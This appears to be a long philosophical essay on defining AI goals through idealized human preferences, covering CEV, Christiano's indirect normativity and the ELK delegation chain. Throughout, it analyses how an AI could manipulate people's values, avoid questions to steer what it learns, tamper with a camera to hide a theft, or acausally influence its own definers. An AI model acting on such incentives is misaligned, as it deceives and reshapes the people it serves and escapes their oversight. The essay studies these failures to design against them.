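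A commenter defends Railton by saying that grass-counting would be good for people if they really were like that, but that we have little reason to think they are. The commenter adds that an informed person would know how strangely the desire had arisen and might well resist it. An advisor's contempt could be an odd side effect like this, or a reasonable response to seeing how much better life can be. It is often hard to tell whether a change in someone's desires reflects a discovery or damage, and asking the idealized person for advice doesn't help with that.

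### Writing the AI proposals as advice

CEV's central phrase, "our wish if we knew more", leaves open whose lives the wish is about. An advice form of CEV might be:

*The AI should do what we would want it to do for people as they are now, in the world as it is now, if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were and had grown up farther together.*

Yudkowsky's diamond example and Arbital's restatement support this reading. In a 2013 comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's article, Yudkowsky says that any rival to CEV would have to provide "useful advice to (designers of) sufficiently advanced AIs", and he describes turning a messy model of human decisions into something suitable for "coherent advice". He wrote this nine years after the original proposal, but it fits the diamond example well.

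A goal for an AI also avoids Southwood's difficulty that perfect deliberators can't agree to a code on our behalf. Idealized people could agree on what an AI should do, much as board members can agree on instructions for a manager.

Southwood warns that advice tailored to people as they are can make too many concessions to them, a mistake he calls the "concessional fallacy". In the charity example, advisors who know how little affluent people give might recommend a smaller share of income than those people ought to give, and so excuse the failure their advice was meant to correct.

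He replies by distinguishing what people won't do from what they wouldn't do even if they had agreed to it. Most people couldn't play a very difficult piano piece flawlessly however firmly they agreed to, so requiring it would be pointless. But if affluent people give little only because they haven't decided to give more, agreeing to give more might change what they do. The deliberators can therefore still require the full share. They can also add a rule for people who fail to give it, much as someone who ought not to shout at her spouse ought to apologize if she does.

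Advisors to an AI could give it instructions with the same structure, such as to encourage people to settle disputes by patient discussion and to help them settle disputes fairly when they lack the time or patience for that. These instructions wouldn't require people to deliberate perfectly, and they wouldn't treat people's impatience as a reason to stop trying. The AI may also be able to do some things itself, such as relieving poverty, that the advisors would otherwise have to persuade people to do.

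Christiano's formalization is already fairly close to the advice form, because nobody uses the virtual person's own behaviour as an example for the rest of us to follow. An explicit version might be:

*The virtual person should report the utility function that he would want an AI to maximize for the people living in the world his data came from.*

The function has to depend on how things come about as well as how they end. In the puzzle example, everyone finishes with the answer whether they work it out or the AI tells them. Even when giving advice, the virtual person would leave out the discovery if he assigned values only to final states of knowledge. Christiano's later proposal has the advice form from the start, because Hugh rates the actions Arthur could take.

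The explicit wording specifies which people the virtual person should think about, but it can't make him care about them. After centuries among copies of himself, he might care more about the copies, and report a function that devotes most of the world's resources to running them. Nobody else's wishes would count against his. CEV would at least compare his wishes with everyone else's. That should help if only a few extrapolated people are indifferent to us, but much less if growing up farther together made most of them look down on the people they used to be.

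The wording of both advice forms also has to keep referring to today's people after the AI has begun to change them.

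## Tying the conditional to the actual world and to present people

Suppose an AI can either help people get what they already want, such as better health and more time with friends, or alter them so that they want nothing but smooth pebbles. If it helps them, their idealized versions would rate the result at 10. If it alters them, the idealized versions of the altered people would rate the result at 12, because pebbles are easy to get and the AI could satisfy their desire almost perfectly. An AI that aims at whatever people would want on reflection might therefore alter everyone.

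The advice form doesn't prevent this, because it settles only which world the idealized people judge. Designers also have to settle whose idealized versions do the judging. An index is a reference point that settles a question of this kind, and designers can easily supply one and assume that it settles both questions.

### The judges and the world they judge

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a world w as how good "I" would judge w to be after an idealized process of reflection. The same judge rates every world. Let J(d, w) be the rating that people with dispositions d (tendencies to form and revise wishes) would give w after this process. Let w_a be the world that results if the AI takes action a.

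- *Index for the judged world:* score action a by J(d, w_a), not by J(d, w\*), where w\* is the world the idealized people live in.
- *Index for the judges:* score action a by J(d_0, w_a), not by J(d_a, w_a), where d_0 is people's dispositions before the AI starts and d_a is their dispositions after action a.

The pebble example needs four ratings, all of them invented:

| | World where the AI helps people as they are | World where the AI alters people and supplies pebbles |
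|---|---|---|
| Judges are the people at the start | 10 | 1 |
| Judges are the altered people | 2 | 12 |

Without an index for the judges, each world is judged by its own people, so the AI compares the 10 with the 12 and alters people. If the people at the start judge both worlds, the AI compares the 10 with the 1 and leaves people as they are. An index for the judged world makes no difference, because the AI evaluates the right world in both cases.

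The altered people might keep their new wishes even after reflection. A woman who learned that an AI had given her a love of pebbles could well want to be rid of it. But the AI gets the 12 only if the new wish survives reflection, so it has a reason to look for alterations that will. For example, it could also remove her dislike of being manipulated.

An AI could also make people agreeable without making them want anything in particular. *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, a forum post about controlling AI, contrasts an "engineered fanatic", who has certain values because the AI put them there, with a "yes-man", who agrees to anything the AI suggests. AIs with very different goals would all benefit from yes-men, so we couldn't expect to detect manipulation by looking for one suspicious set of values.

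### What the word "actually" does

Philosophers can keep the judges fixed by using a word such as "actually". In "everyone who is actually rich could have been poor", "actually" picks out the people who are rich in our world, and the rest of the sentence is about how else their lives could have gone. Without it, the sentence might seem to describe a world in which people are rich and poor at once.

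Logicians usually give "actually" two rules. If something is true, then it is actually true. If it is actually true, then it is necessarily actually true, because the word refers to our world whichever possibility we are considering. If it rained in Paris today, "it actually rained in Paris today" remains true even when we consider a possibility in which Paris stayed dry.

The same word can go into a definition of value:

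X is good if and only if people, with the dispositions they actually have, would want X after ideal reflection.

In a possible world where everyone loves pebbles, pebbles aren't especially good by this definition, because only our dispositions count. The word "actually" means that we use only the top row of the table.

In a 1980 paper on two notions of necessity, Martin Davies and Lloyd Humberstone combined "actually" with another operator, "fixedly". A statement is fixedly actually true if, whichever world we treat as actual, the statement is true in that world. In the table, this means moving diagonally, from the 10 to the 12, because the judges change along with the world. An AI that alters people is scoring worlds along this diagonal.

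In a 1989 paper on dispositional theories of value, David Lewis proposed that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, by which he meant imagining it as fully as possible. This seems to make values depend on our psychology, so that seasickness and petty sleaze would have been values if we had been disposed to value them. Lewis considered adding "actually" to the definition, which blocks that conclusion because the dispositions we in fact have would still be the standard.

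Lewis thought this made the worry harder to express but didn't remove it. If people had been disposed to value seasickness, they could have used the word "value" just as we do, with "actually" in its definition. The word "actually" would then have referred to *their* world and so to *their* dispositions, so they would have spoken truly when they called seasickness a value.

How much this matters for a theory of value is debatable, but it matters a good deal for an AI, because the altered people could apply the same definition, "what people would want with the dispositions they actually have", to themselves. They would be on the bottom row of the table, where pebbles beat the alternative by 12 to 2.

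When a philosopher uses "actually", the word refers to a particular world. But an AI choosing between two actions helps decide which world will be the actual one, and if it alters people, the altered people will be the actual people. The AI's goal therefore has to include a date to fix which people it refers to. "People as they were at noon on the day before the AI started" refers to the same people whatever the AI does next, but "people as they actually are" may not.

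### Changing the programmer to want iron

Yudkowsky, in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), described the danger of an AI whose goal is "Do what I want". In his example, the AI gets 20 points for 20 units of X if the programmer weakly wants X, 60 points for 30 units of Y if he strongly wants Y, and nothing for anything he doesn't want. If X is hard to obtain, the AI will make the programmer strongly want Y and then produce a lot of it. Y might be iron atoms, which are very stable.

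Yudkowsky argued that designers can't patch this goal by forbidding things:

- If they stop the AI from caring how strongly the programmer wants something, it still has a reason to make him want whatever it can supply with the greatest certainty.
- If they forbid it to change the programmer at all, it can't talk to him, since talking to people changes them.
- If they forbid particular ways of changing him, it has a reason to search for ways they didn't think of.

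He compared the AI to an odd calculator. When someone enters 2 + 3, it works out what it will itself display rather than the sum, so any number it displays is correct. In his view, people asking what is right are like a normal calculator, which works out the sum. They are asking something like "What will save my friends from getting hurt?", and they wouldn't accept an answer that became right only because someone had altered them to agree with it.

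Several readers suggested holding the programmer's wishes constant in the calculation. One proposed defining human values by what happened before the AI started running, and objected that this fairly obvious fix looks like a patch, though Yudkowsky had said no patch was possible. The fix works on Yudkowsky's example. If the programmer weakly wants X at the start, 20 units of X are worth 20 points and any amount of iron is worth nothing, even if the AI could make him love iron.

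The disagreement is partly about what counts as a patch. Yudkowsky's three examples leave the AI with a reason to alter the programmer and are meant to stop it from acting on that reason. Indexing the judges removes the reason, so the AI can talk to the programmer freely. This is close to Yudkowsky's view that "right" refers to a fixed question. But he thought the question was extremely complicated and that nobody could write it out, so an AI would have to find it by studying people.

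### An AI that is still learning what people want

Armstrong's 2015 paper is an early formal statement of an AI's incentive to influence the values it learns, which Yudkowsky had described informally. In Armstrong's main example, an AI can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It thinks there is a 50% chance that only cakes matter and a 50% chance that only deaths matter, and in each case more is better. It can ask which is right before it acts.

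Suppose the AI has worked out that if it asks, it will be told that cake is right. It would then bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays evenly split between cake and death, so three deaths are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to it. It therefore avoids asking and causes the deaths. If the numbers were reversed, with three cakes or one death, it would ask, even if it had to give up some value to do so.

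This AI goes wrong by treating the answer as something that *makes* cake right. Armstrong's general formula scores the world that results from an action, and also uses that world to determine how likely each set of values is to be correct. The AI can therefore move along the diagonal of the pebble table by bringing about a world whose facts favour values that are easy to satisfy.

The example changes if the judges are indexed, so that what is right depends on people as they were before the AI started. Suppose the answer is reliable evidence about those people. If the AI knows that the answer would be "cake", it already has that evidence without asking. It now gives the deaths no value and scores 1 for baking the cake whether or not it asks, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question.

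Armstrong states a general condition for an AI with no reason to steer its own learning, which he calls "conservation of expected ethics". For every action a and every candidate set of values u:

Expected value of P(u is correct), after action a = P(u is correct) now

The AI can still learn a lot. An honest answer might move its probability from 50% to 0% or 100%, but if it thinks these are equally likely, the average is still 50%. Armstrong adds that the same must hold given any further fact. Otherwise the AI could avoid learning something like "the right option is the harder one", which favours neither cake nor death in itself but still lowers its expected score.

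He was unsure how to design an AI that meets his conditions. Tying the values to past people meets the first condition, as long as the AI's action neither affects what those people would conclude nor provides evidence about it.

The conditional should be tied to present people, not to the AI's current opinion of them. Armstrong shows this with an AI that judges its future actions by its present, divided values. If it asks, it expects to bake one cake half the time, which it now values at 0.5, and to cause three deaths the other half, which it now values at 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average, while not asking is worth 1.5, so again it won't ask. An AI like this keeps its first guess about people, however bad that guess was.

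### Letting the standard change without rewarding the AI for changing it

Designers who want an AI's values to keep up with people's can use a method that Armstrong calls value-change indifference. Whenever the AI switches from values u to values v, it receives a correction that cancels whatever it would have gained or lost by switching:

New score = v − (expected v after the switch) + (expected u without the switch)

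Suppose the AI expects a score of 10 if it keeps serving people's present wishes and 12 if it comes to serve a wish for pebbles. After the switch, its expected score is 12 − 12 + 10 = 10, so it has no reason to cause or prevent the switch.

This indifference has drawbacks. The AI wouldn't protect people from someone else who wanted to alter them, unless their present wishes gave it a reason to. It would also sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain in what it values now. Armstrong accepts this as part of the design, though he admits it may be undesirable. The method also works only for changes the designers have told the AI to accept, so they still need to know which changes it should accept.

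*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, which credits the idea to Chris Olah, suggests another way to take away the reward. The AI first predicts some quantity, such as people's values, assuming it takes a baseline action. It then predicts the outcome of the action it is considering, assuming people's values stay as first predicted. The score therefore leaves out any effect the action has through people's values.

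If the ratings in the pebble table carry over, an AI whose baseline is helping people as they are compares a rating of 10 for helping with 1 for altering, so it keeps helping them. But an AI whose baseline is altering people compares 2 for helping with 12 for altering, so it alters them. If the baseline is whatever the AI expects to do, then expecting to follow either policy gives it a reason to follow that policy. A baseline of doing nothing avoids this, but the AI must then work out what people would value in a world where it never acted, and in that world some other AI might have altered them.

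### The cost of fixing the judges

An AI whose goal is indexed to people at a fixed date can ignore later changes in values that nobody would object to. Suppose the people at that date rate quiet streets at 8 and streets with music at 3, while their grandchildren, whom nobody has manipulated, come to rate quiet streets at 2 and streets with music at 9. An AI that follows the original ratings keeps the streets quiet even though the grandchildren would prefer music.

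The people at the start may care about their grandchildren. If they add 10 to any world in which later generations get what they have freely come to want, musical streets score 13 and quiet ones 8. Keeping the original people as judges therefore doesn't have to stop later generations from getting what they want, provided the judges give enough weight to those wants. The judges also need a careful definition of "freely", because the AI could give the grandchildren a taste for pebbles instead of music, and a careless definition would count that taste as freely acquired.

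Yudkowsky answered that the index fixes people's ways of changing as well as their present values. In the comments on his article, the philosopher Toby Ord asked him about Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. Yudkowsky replied that the starting point includes both Mary's present concern and her responsiveness to arguments, so extrapolating from it may well lead to valuing everyone's pleasure.

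Ord then asked whether two good changes could add up to a bad one. He described a person whose original self approves of her second self, and whose second self approves of her third, but whose original self doesn't approve of the third. "That's progress," Yudkowsky replied, adding that the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of our civilization. If he is right, the AI has to judge each change by the standards people hold just before it, rather than just asking the people at the start to rate the final result. A series of approved changes might then lead to a result that the people at the start would hate.

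Yudkowsky approved of changes that come from learning a fact and disapproved of changes that come from a drug. A commenter pointed out that he would also distrust an AI that persuaded him using only facts, since the order of the facts might matter. Suppose the AI can supply what people end up wanting to a value of 10 if they hear argument A before argument B, and to a value of 12 if they hear B first. An AI that accepts all changes due to argument will begin with B. Yudkowsky's main idea for handling this was to consider all the orders together and see where they agree, without letting the AI choose one.

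Tying an AI to the people alive at a particular date can also mean starting from bad values. Tom McCabe, another commenter, asked whether someone born in 1800 who travelled to the present would be right to dismiss our arguments against slavery. Many of the people an AI would have been tied to in 1800 thought slavery was acceptable. Defenders can reply that idealization would have corrected them. But an idealization strong enough to do that is also more likely to have side effects, and with a weaker one the result depends more on the date chosen.

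No date is obviously right. The natural choice is the day the AI starts, but by then people will have spent years talking to earlier AI systems, and its developers could run an advertising campaign the month before. A date thirty years earlier would avoid some of this influence but would leave out everyone under thirty. Choosing the population is just as hard. A newborn baby has hardly any dispositions to idealize, and it is hard to explain why she should count while a baby born the next morning doesn't. Because CEV is a starting process that can replace itself, the first people consulted could settle this question, but the designers still have to choose those people.

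### Influence without causation

The AI can't alter people who lived before it started, but its choices may still be connected with their verdict. Two calculators of the same model will display the same answer to the same sum, though neither affects the other. Similarly, if an idealized person predicts how an AI will reason, his prediction will match the AI's reasoning because he is working through the same steps.

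The virtual person in Christiano's formalization might be able to predict the AI in detail. Suppose he would like to report a demanding utility function, on which the AI could score 10. If he predicts that the AI would pursue it carelessly, he will settle for an easier function, on which the AI could score 12. An AI that understood this would have a reason to be careless with demanding goals, since an AI that is careless with them gets the easier function. The result of idealizing him therefore depends on what the AI is like, even though the data about him and d_0 stay the same. The index for the judges treats that result as given.

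An AI that considers only what its actions cause would ignore this connection, but one with a logical decision theory would take it into account. Such an AI chooses as if it were deciding the result of its reasoning everywhere that reasoning occurs, including inside someone else's prediction. Philosophers and AI researchers call this influence "acausal."

In a 2012 online discussion of the formalization, Wei Dai asked whether the AI might use acausal control to get the hypothetical human to produce a definition that was easy to maximize. After further thought, he considered this possibility a fairly strong argument against indirect normativity, whatever the hypothetical human is supposed to report.

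Vladimir Nesov, another participant, answered that the simulated process should take no input from the AI and should report its result blindly, so that the AI doesn't control it. He compared this to keeping a dangerous AI in a box, except that here the simulated people are inside the box and have to keep the AI out. They should avoid running the AI within their simulation for the same reason they should avoid running any other dangerous AI.

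Christiano replied that once the simulated people were powerful enough, they *would* let the AI in, or write a utility function that refers to it, because that is how they would control it. Nesov then distinguished between controlling how much utility there is, which the AI is supposed to do by acting well, and controlling the researchers who are deciding what utility means, which it must not do. Dai suggested that Christiano might regard this distinction as a useful safety rule that the simulated people could relax once they understood enough theory to reason about the AI safely.

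Nesov's rule removes the most direct route, but it may not be enough. The virtual person knows that he is choosing a goal for an AI, and he could work out a lot about such AIs without a message from one. If the designers forbade him to think about how the AI will behave, he couldn't consider how it might misuse the goal he chooses, which is one of the main things we would want him to consider.

A commenter on *An argument against indirect normativity* argues that a distant agent might be able to take over any AI with a logical decision theory by blackmailing it, whether or not the AI's goal is indirect. Blackmail is therefore no special reason to avoid idealized targets. Dai's problem is more specific to them, because a fixed list of goals doesn't refer to a hypothetical person whose report could depend on the AI's choices.

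### Claiming a match only where the condition holds

Idealization changes the people it starts from, even if the AI has no influence on them. For example, the citizens worn out by three hundred years of simulated debate might still want the AI to decide everything when they are asked about the people they used to be. The AI would then stop consulting anyone, although the index picks out the right people and the AI has asked about the right world.

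The philosopher Crispin Wright found a way to avoid relying on people whom the condition has changed. In his 1992 book on truth and objectivity, he replaced the usual definition by hypothetical with a weaker claim, known as a provisional biconditional:

- *Usual form:* P if and only if, were C to hold, R would hold.
- *Provisional form:* if C holds, then P if and only if R.

For colours, the provisional form might be that if a person with normal sight looks at something in good light, then it is red if and only if she judges it to be red. Johnston's shy chameleon, which turns red when anyone looks at it, refutes the usual form but not the provisional one. When someone is looking, the chameleon is red and she judges it to be red. When nobody is looking, C is false, and the provisional form implies nothing about the chameleon's colour.

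The same is true of the cinema example. A fully informed woman has no reason or wish to look up the film times, so her wishes match her good. The provisional form implies nothing, true or false, about a woman who doesn't know the times.

This suits Wright's purpose, which was to ask whether people's judgments under good conditions help determine the facts or only track them. He could study cases where the conditions hold, as they do every day for colour. We can then extend the results to unseen things by adding the premise that looking at a thing doesn't change its colour. With that premise, a tomato in a closed cupboard is red because people judge tomatoes to be red when they look.

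An AI needs guidance about people who have not gone through the idealization. If C is "people have debated for three hundred years", C will be false in every situation the AI faces for a very long time. In those situations, the provisional form is compatible with anything the AI might do, including consulting people, ignoring them or giving them pebbles. To extend the verdict to us, as we do with the tomato, the AI's designers would need the premise that three hundred years of debate wouldn't change what is good for people, which the critic denies.

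The AI could instead make C true by getting everyone to hold the debate. The AI could then use the verdict to decide how to treat the people who had taken part, but it would have had no guidance for the first three hundred years.

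## Keeping the deliberators close to real people

If the trouble with idealized targets is that idealization changes people, designers could idealize them less. One more day of thinking about a question changes people far less than three hundred years of debate could. After that day they are still tired, busy and forgetful, and they still need a cooling-off period before they sign a loan agreement. But they also know hardly anything more than we do, which is a serious drawback, since ignorance was the reason for idealizing. Christiano's later proposal tries to avoid this drawback by joining many short steps into a long one.

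### One day at a time

The proposal appears in an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group. The report is mainly about a different problem, which it illustrates with an AI that guards a diamond while its owner watches the room through a camera. The AI might find a plan that tampers with the camera, so that the diamond still seems to be there after a thief has taken it. The AI's predictions take the tampering into account, so in some sense it knows the diamond is gone, but nothing makes it tell the owner. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting the AI to report such facts honestly.

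The appendix makes the large assumption that someone has solved this problem, at least for plain questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a later contest that drew 197 proposals, most of which explored approaches the group had already considered.

Honest answers to plain questions don't settle what an AI should do. "How good are the consequences of this action?" isn't a plain question, and judging the far future may take ideas that nobody has yet. For example, people might need better concepts than ours to decide whether some alien form of life matters morally. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask today's person whom she would trust with the decision, and the AI works forward from there:

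1. The AI considers many actions and predicts the world that would follow each one. Most of these worlds contain people to whom today's person, H_0, could hand over the decision. Usually they are versions of herself a day later.
2. H_0 compares the candidates. One might be herself tomorrow if the AI locks the door tonight, and another herself tomorrow if it doesn't. She asks the AI what happens to each of them, and if one misses a meal, she will probably prefer the other. She judges only what happens during that day and ignores the long-run consequences.
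3. Her favourite becomes H_1. The AI predicts whom H_1 would choose from the same range of worlds, and that person becomes H_2.
4. The AI continues in this way for a long time, until it reaches a final delegate, H_limit.
5. The AI takes the action that it predicts H_limit would like best.

If T_n(h) is how far H_n would trust candidate h with the decision, the rule is:

H_(n+1) = the candidate h with the highest T_n(h)

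Score of action a = how much H_limit would like a

H_0 usually trusts a near-future self, but she can choose someone else if she is about to die or thinks another person is wiser.

These steps are simplified. Christiano and colleagues add that, in reality, people at every stage should also help choose between worlds according to how much they like what is happening in them. This matters for the conditional fallacy because people who still have a need can express it before reflection removes it. In the riddle example, H_limit has long known that the answer is a towel, so she has nothing left to discover. But H_0 doesn't know the answer, and she can compare a tomorrow in which she solves the riddle with one in which the AI tells her the answer. The AI can say that she solves it without giving the answer away, so she can rate the first tomorrow at 10 and the second at 6.

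The AI doesn't have to predict H_limit's opinions in any detail. Christiano and colleagues assume that people are happy for the AI to wait while they make up their minds, and that it can easily keep them safe in the meantime. The AI also gathers resources that they could later use for many purposes. To see that this plan is good, it needs to predict little more than that future people would be unhappy to find themselves powerless.

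Christiano and colleagues offer the definition to show that honest answers to plain questions might be enough to guide a powerful AI. They don't claim that the definition is precise or necessarily desirable.

### Why Christiano replaced the earlier version

Christiano gave his reasons in an online exchange about the report. One concern about his 2012 formalization was that an AI might be capable enough to gain power but still unable to reason about such an abstract definition. The new version uses fairly easy predictions about people and predictions about the future that any AI would have to make to gain power.

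He also worried that the hypothetical people in the earlier version were so unlike real people that they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different conclusions from ours. This concern is close to the conditional fallacy, but he considered it more minor than the practical difficulty.

In the new version, everyone in the chain lives in the real world, with an AI to defend them. They can hand the decision to a simulation of hypothetical people, but only if they choose to. The delegates also decide, one day at a time, how long to keep thinking and in what conditions. In the 2012 version, the designers made those choices.

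Christiano would like the people in the chain to be indistinguishable from real ones. He doesn't want any of them to notice that no AI would bring about a world like theirs and conclude that they are helping to define a utility function.

Such a realization could easily change what people say they want. Suppose an AI predicts how a woman would answer if someone asked her whether her town should spend its money on a festival or on a flood wall that would take ten years to build. If she believes the town is real, she may well choose the wall. But if she knows that the town exists only in a prediction covering the next month, she has good reason to choose the festival, because no flood will ever reach the predicted town, even though the real one still has to worry about floods.

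She could still recommend the wall if she were thinking about the real town. But she would have to care about people she will never meet, and an advisor might not. If she can't tell that she is hypothetical, she only has to care about her own town.

So the hypothetical woman gives a better answer if she is mistaken about her own situation. She believes the town is real, which is false in her case but true for the woman she stands in for. Real people who know how their AI makes decisions might also start to wonder whether they are hypothetical. That needn't spoil the result, as long as the real and hypothetical people have the same doubts and give them the same weight.

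### Objections to the chain

A commenter in the same exchange doubted that an AI could predict people so far along the chain. Suppose each delegate chooses a successor who has a 50% chance of existing. After 20 steps, the AI has to predict someone whose chance of existing is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. An AI can gain power by predicting likely futures, so it may never have learned to predict people in such an improbable one.

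Christiano and colleagues deal with part of this problem by having delegates choose between probability distributions. If the best available action leads to a well-fed successor 90% of the time and a hungry one 10% of the time, H_0 has to accept or reject the whole gamble. This stops her from picking only the lucky outcome, but the chain could still lead to unfamiliar worlds.

Christiano replied that he wants the delegates to be very similar to the people who will actually exist. Very alien people scare him, partly because an AI would find them hard to reason about and they might behave strangely. He added that the AI would reason about future people only abstractly and couldn't predict any of their statements in detail. This makes the AI's task easier, but it doesn't guarantee that the people in the chain stay familiar. The 2021 report says it is unclear whether we can reasonably expect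 an AI to answer the conditional questions the chain requires.

The commenter also asked how the AI could find out what H_limit thinks it should do *today*, since H_limit will be absorbed in her own life. The obvious method is to copy her, put the copy in a virtual environment, explain H_0's situation and ask. But the copy would then know that she wasn't living in the real world, which Christiano wanted to avoid.

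Christiano's answer was that, ideally, the AI would ask people only what they want their own future to look like. Suppose people in one possible future want a hospital, and their AI can't build it because it saved no money twenty years earlier. In another future, it saved the money and can build the hospital. The AI can work out that it should start saving now. Christiano describes the AI as "backing up" to explore a different future. The people who wanted the hospital never have to judge today's decision, and they don't know that the AI is about to back up.

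This works only while people don't realize what went wrong. As they become wiser, they may recognize a mistake in their past. If they report it, the AI will choose a different past, and they will never exist. Suppose their world is worth 6, and a world without the mistake would be worth 9. If they add 5 to any world that contains them, they rate their own at 11 and report no mistake. H_0 doesn't have this incentive, because she exists whichever future the AI chooses. The delegates want to protect their own future only because the hypothetical has put them in it, so this is the conditional fallacy again. Making the delegates more like real people doesn't help, since real people want to go on existing.

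Christiano raised this difficulty himself and said it isn't clear how to handle it. If people regret a mistake in their own early deliberation, he thinks the problem affects every approach. But if they dislike something the AI did early and keep quiet to save themselves, the problem is more specific to the chain. People might even search for signs that a possible future is "theirs" and prefer it for that reason. The AI would then have no incentive to gather resources, because people would claim to be satisfied without them.

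Christiano didn't see how to restore the incentive without giving up another safeguard. The 2021 report separates the person who evaluates a world from the people who live in it, so that an AI can't improve its score by making people easy to please, as it did with the pebble lovers. Christiano thinks many other ways of defining values have even worse problems of this kind. He thinks approaches that avoid indirect normativity seem to escape these problems only by being very vague about what "values" means.

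### Shortening the conversation

Philosophers have also tried smaller hypotheticals. Kate Manne's theory ties a person's reasons to what would motivate her after a conversation with an ideal advisor, and Hyun describes how Manne deals with cases like the cinema example. Mr. Thirsty wants gin and thinks his glass contains it, but it contains petrol. He has a reason to find out what is in the glass. After a full conversation with the advisor, he would already know, so he would have no wish to find out.

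Manne's solution is to consider a shorter conversation. The advisor tells him only that the glass doesn't contain what he thinks, and asks whether he would like to know what it does contain. He says yes, because he now knows enough to want to find out but not so much that he has lost interest.

Hyun accepts this as a plausible reply about Mr. Thirsty, but not about Ms. Introvert, who is exhausted by any conversation, or Mrs. Prideful, who is demoralized by a far more rational advisor. Mr. Thirsty loses interest because of what the advisor tells him, so the advisor can prevent this by telling him less. The two women change as soon as the conversation starts, so shortening it wouldn't help.

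The delegation chain does somewhat better with Ms. Introvert because it begins with the actual woman. If she actually asks the AI about her possible tomorrows, and this tires her as much as talking to a friend, then she really is tired and may no longer be lonely. She no longer has the same reason to call her friend, so what she wants and what is good for her have changed together. But if the AI only *predicts* how she would answer, Hyun's objection applies again, because the conversation that would have tired her and eased her loneliness never took place.

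Mrs. Prideful remains a problem even if the AI consults her in real life, because meeting a machine that reasons far better than she does could leave her indifferent to whether a successor had eaten. Christiano and colleagues assume that the people in the chain are basically reasonable, which excludes her. That assumption is less safe if living alongside such machines affects many people in a similar but milder way.

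An AI also needs to know how long the conversation should be, a question Manne can leave open. As Hyun restates her view, a person has a reason to do something only if there is *some* conversation, perhaps a short one, that would leave her motivated to do it. The right length can therefore vary from one reason to another. Mr. Thirsty wants to investigate the glass after the short conversation but only wants to get rid of it after the long one, so an AI that predicts both responses needs a rule for choosing between them. The delegation chain suggests one, since each person in it judges the day ahead of her with the knowledge she has at the time.

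### Whether small changes add up

The citizens who grew sick of three hundred years of debate were only slightly wearier each day than the day before, and on any given day they might have been happy to trust the people they would be the next day. But over about 110,000 days, those slight changes added up to a large one.

But the steps let people change course. Citizens who notice they are getting tired can choose to debate less the next day, or pass the decision to someone less tired. They couldn't do this if the designers had fixed the length of the debate in advance.

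Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that small errors at each step could make the process go badly wrong. They regard this risk as reasonable and essentially inevitable, because ordinary life depends on the same "bucket brigade", in which people make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow and hope that their later selves will reach good conclusions. An AI that acts on those choices makes them more consequential, but people can still be as cautious as before.

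How risky this is depends on whether people can undo their errors. Suppose each daily step has an independent 1% chance of causing a permanent error. The chance of avoiding one for 100 days is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. For a 90% chance of avoiding one for three hundred years, the daily risk would have to be about one in a million. People notice and correct many of their mistakes, so these figures are probably too pessimistic. They would be more realistic for mistakes that keep people from recognizing them as mistakes.

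Deliberate manipulation might have this effect. In an example from the 2021 report, a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible chooses a ten-second advertisement for someone to watch. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are great and devotes her time to making them. She can look back over her reasoning without finding anything wrong.

Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing her with the people she could have become. Before she watched the advertisement, she had no strong preference about which advertisement to see. Suppose 999 of 1,000 possible advertisements would have left her thinking a world full of paperclips was bad. The AI can then discount the one exception without knowing how the manipulation worked, or even that there was any.

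This comparison can also go wrong. If people could reason properly only in the air they are used to, and slight changes in its composition slowly drove them crazy, they would go crazy in most of the atmospheres an AI might consider. An AI that trusted the most common result would then treat craziness as the proper outcome of deliberation. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give extra weight to the conditions most like those humans are adapted to. The people in the chain need familiar surroundings as well as familiar minds. But favoring familiar surroundings could also count against improvements, since a world without hunger or war would be unlike anything in human history.

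*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a paper on aligning AI systems together with institutions, suggests a different safeguard: we could require a new value to be a demonstrable improvement on an earlier one before accepting it. This might catch the citizens' gradual loss of interest in governing themselves, even if each day's change was too small to worry anyone. But someone would have to explain why the loss wasn't an improvement. The paper accepts that guarding against harmful drift requires a stance on which values are better, and looks for one in theories of how people reflect on their values. Designers would then have to choose a theory, although the chain was supposed to leave such choices to the delegates.

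### Letting real people deliberate

An AI could also wait for people to deliberate in real life, and protect them while they do. A researcher from ARC recommends something like this in reply to a forum question, *How is ARC planning to use ELK?* He would be happy if AI gave people the time, space and safety to figure out what they want, and kept their options open. He doesn't want AI to replace the normal process of moral deliberation, and says every proposal he has seen for doing so seemed really bad to him. If AI does take part, he wants people to decide when and how, without pressure to deploy it just to keep up with competitors.

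Christiano's *Decoupling deliberation from competition* explains how this might work. Alice and Bob want to think about their values, but they are also competing for money and power, and years of competition would change them both. It would be hard for them to agree to stop competing until they had finished thinking, so each could instead have an AI that competes on their behalf and keeps them safe. Once they know what they want, they can tell their AIs how to use whatever influence they have gained. If the AIs shield them well enough, the competition should have little effect on what they conclude.

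If Alice has actually deliberated, her AI is serving the same person who gave the verdict, so it doesn't need to assume that deliberation would leave her good unchanged. If a whole country really does debate for three hundred years and grows tired of it, its citizens may then be right to let an AI make more of their decisions.

But they would also be deciding for their children, who heard none of the debates and may want a say. Applying the tired citizens' verdict to these children repeats the original mistake, although the people who gave it are now real. Keeping options open would therefore require letting each generation reopen the question.

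Real deliberation could also go badly. In a discussion of Christiano's post, Wei Dai suggests that people may have learned to reason well partly because competition forced them to. Without that pressure, standards of reasoning might drift at random, as fashions do. Dai thinks people could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value by deliberating badly. Christiano guesses that about 10% would be lost to failures that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% to harder ones. These are rough personal estimates, and Dai concedes that there is no direct evidence of permanent decline.

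Christiano worries about the easier failures mainly because people might use AI to lock in a poor view before they have had a chance to reconsider it, so he is inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment. Such restrictions would help with any change that wears off, such as exhaustion, but not with a change that removes people's wish to reconsider.

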